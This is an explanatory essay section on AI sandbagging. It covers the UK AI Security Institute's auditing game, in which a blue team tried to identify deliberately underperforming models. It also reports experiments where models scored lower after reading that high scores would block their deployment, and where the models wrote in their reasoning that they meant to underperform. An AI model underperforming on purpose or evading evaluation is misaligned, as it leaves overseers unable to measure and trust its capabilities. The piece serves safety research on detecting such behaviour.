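### The UK AI Security Institute's auditing game

In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published a blind trial of many of these methods, which it ran with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two, Cedar and Oak, underperformed on purpose, and the other three were benign. A blue team of the same size had to work out which were which. The tests included general reasoning, programming, graduate-level science, tic-tac-toe and *capture-the-flag* exercises, where an agent tries to break into a computer system to find hidden text.

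Both sandbagging models had password locks, so the red team could prove that the models still had the skill. The benign models couldn't score more than five points below the models they came from. Some had harmless quirks, such as Baobab's overuse of double negatives.

To win, the blue team had to give each sandbagging model at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and each benign model no more than 50%. It also had to support its accusations with evidence that a referee could follow. These were its overall estimates:

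| Model | What it did | Estimate, phase one | Estimate, phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed on capture-the-flag | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, but it couldn't train the models. It classified only Oak correctly, and it reported that Cedar was the only one of the five fit to deploy. Even its success with Oak was partly luck. Oak was sandbagging on capture-the-flag and not on the reasoning test, but the team was more confident that it was sandbagging on the reasoning test (92%) than on capture-the-flag (75%).

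The transcripts were misleading in both directions. Cedar's wrong answers looked like a weaker model's ordinary mistakes. An automated reader flagged the benign Baobab as sandbagging, partly because its 49.9% score on the science test was so close to half. Yew was a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with extra layers that only made it look bigger. The blue team had the original for comparison and knew it was benign, but found the copy's failures suspicious because they expected more from an apparently larger model.

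Prompting didn't help much either. The team tried sixteen system prompts, including irrelevant ones such as Bible verses, and several raised the benign models' scores at least as much as Cedar's. The probes correctly flagged Cedar on many tests, but they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. Each training run used a single correct solution to the test in question, written by a Claude model. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the team correctly changed its mind about Cedar. It also became less suspicious of Maple. But it ran out of time before it could train Yew, or train Oak on capture-the-flag, and training Oak on other tests did not change its capture-the-flag score. The team therefore dropped its correct accusation of Oak and finished with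 2 of the 5 models right.

The institute later confirmed that one demonstration would have raised Oak's capture-the-flag score by about 35 points. On every test where the two sandbagging models had underperformed, one demonstration of that test restored their full performance. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests didn't raise their scores.

Benign models sometimes improved too. One demonstration raised Baobab's science score by 10 points, and the unmodified Llama-3.1-8B gained 10 points on one set of reasoning questions. Most models reached nearly 100% at tic-tac-toe after training, because the opponent always made the same moves and a model could win by copying the demonstration. Even Oak's 35-point gain on capture-the-flag was ambiguous. Its password raised that score by only 13 points, so most of the gain couldn't have come from undoing the sandbagging.

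Five models are too few to estimate how often any method works, and tossing a coin for each would get 2.5 right on average. In an earlier practice game with simpler models, the blue team found one of the two sandbagging models and didn't accuse any benign ones. The final game shows that these methods can fail against determined opponents, but they might not do as badly on a model that nobody had prepared to fool them.

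### Why sandbagging is easier to remove than to detect

To remove sandbagging, an evaluator only has to make sure that no model performs below its ability. Fine-tuning on one demonstration did this for Cedar and Oak. It also improved Baobab, a benign model, but that doesn't matter for this purpose. Detecting sandbagging requires explaining why a score rose, because a benign model may also improve if it had misunderstood the task or if it learned something from the demonstration, as it could from any fine-tuning.

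False alarms matter more if sandbagging is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 models sandbag, and training raises the scores of all 50 and of a fifth of the 950 benign models (190) by at least 10 points. Only 50 of the 240 models with a large rise, or 21%, would be sandbagging. An evaluator who accused all 240 would be wrong about 190 of them, but the scores of all 50 sandbagging models would now reflect what they can do.

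*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* therefore recommends that developers train models on the tests before measuring dangerous capabilities. For open-ended work such as research, though, nobody may be able to write correct demonstrations to train on. The institute also warns that a model that underperforms in pursuit of a goal might do well in training and then underperform again afterwards.

Detecting sandbagging would be useful even if developers could always remove it. A developer that finds real sandbagging learns something important about its model's behavior, and would probably want to investigate the cause before trusting the model with anything else.

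### Do models sandbag without training?

The models in the auditing game underperformed because people had trained them to. Some evidence suggests that models also underperform deliberately without such training, but much of it comes from tests where the prompt asks for underperformance or gives a reason for it.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes an early and widely cited experiment by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, in which a system prompt told a model to give a wrong answer whenever the right one might provide dangerous information. The model did so, although it gave the right answers under control instructions. This shows that a model can underperform selectively on request.

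Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, used a less direct prompt. It gave models the goal of advancing mathematical research and information that they wouldn't be deployed if they got more than 50% of the answers right. Summerfield and colleagues report that the model they discuss did worse with this information than without it, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. According to Tice and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet underperformed even when the prompt didn't give it a goal, apparently because it was trying to be helpful.

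Tice and colleagues adapted that second version for Mistral Large, the model in the last row of the noise results. The system prompt told the model to do as well as it could. The model then read a developer's note saying that a high score in mathematics would prevent its deployment, and it did worse. In the control condition, the note said that a *low* score would prevent deployment.

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, compare research on AI deception to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Researchers reported that chimpanzees were forming sentences. Herbert Terrace then reviewed recordings of a chimpanzee called Nim and found that its trainers had been unconsciously prompting its signs. They argue that the prompts in AI deception experiments may likewise produce the behaviour that the researchers report.

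They make this objection to van der Weij and colleagues' experiment, whose results could also be explained by models' tendency to follow instructions. They raise a similar problem with prompts that give a model one goal and then hint at another. A model that acts on the hint may be scheming, or it may have taken the hint as an instruction. They suggest testing this by creating the same conflict in a harmless setting, where a model might be told to recommend one dessert but also read that another is better. If it wavers just as much over desserts, scheming isn't needed to explain its behaviour in the more alarming version.

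Underperformance can still be a problem when a model is only following instructions. Tice and colleagues count underperformance as sandbagging if either the model or its developer initiates it, and a developer that wanted to avoid regulation could instruct its model to underperform. Van der Weij and colleagues' result is a relevant warning for anyone evaluating such a model, even if it doesn't show what models do without that instruction.

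The Mistral Large experiment partly addresses the objection about missing controls. Its two conditions differ only in which result would prevent deployment, so the note's length or distracting content can't explain the difference in results. But the model may have read the note as a hint about what the developers wanted. Tice and colleagues also made sure that the model opened the relevant file before every question, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model would find such a note and act on it in ordinary use. A useful further control would be a note that gives a trivial reason for keeping the score low, such as saving the graders some paperwork. If Mistral Large underperformed just as much, that would favour instruction-following over concern about deployment as the explanation.

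This dispute is mostly about motives. Whatever the reason, Mistral Large scored below its ability after reading the note, so an evaluator who relied on that score would have underestimated the model.

A model's written reasoning doesn't settle whether a low score was deliberate either, even if the model says it intends to underperform. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that models underperformed more when researchers designed the context to make them more aware of being tested. But on programming tasks, models sometimes wrote that they intended to underperform and then produced correct code. The paper suggests that code is harder to get wrong on purpose because it has to run.

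More recent evidence suggests that this behaviour isn't common in models that outside researchers can download. Before they gave Kimi its hidden goal, Haroen and colleagues looked for a model that behaved well only because it suspected it was being watched. They tested 13 open-weight reasoning models in scenarios with threats such as shutdown or new restrictions, and none did so reliably. The models usually either refused to misbehave, citing honesty, or misbehaved despite recognising the test. The scenarios were simple and obviously artificial, and the researchers used them to test for concealed motives in general rather than sandbagging. They also relied on the models' written reasoning, so they could have missed a model that concealed its motives there too.
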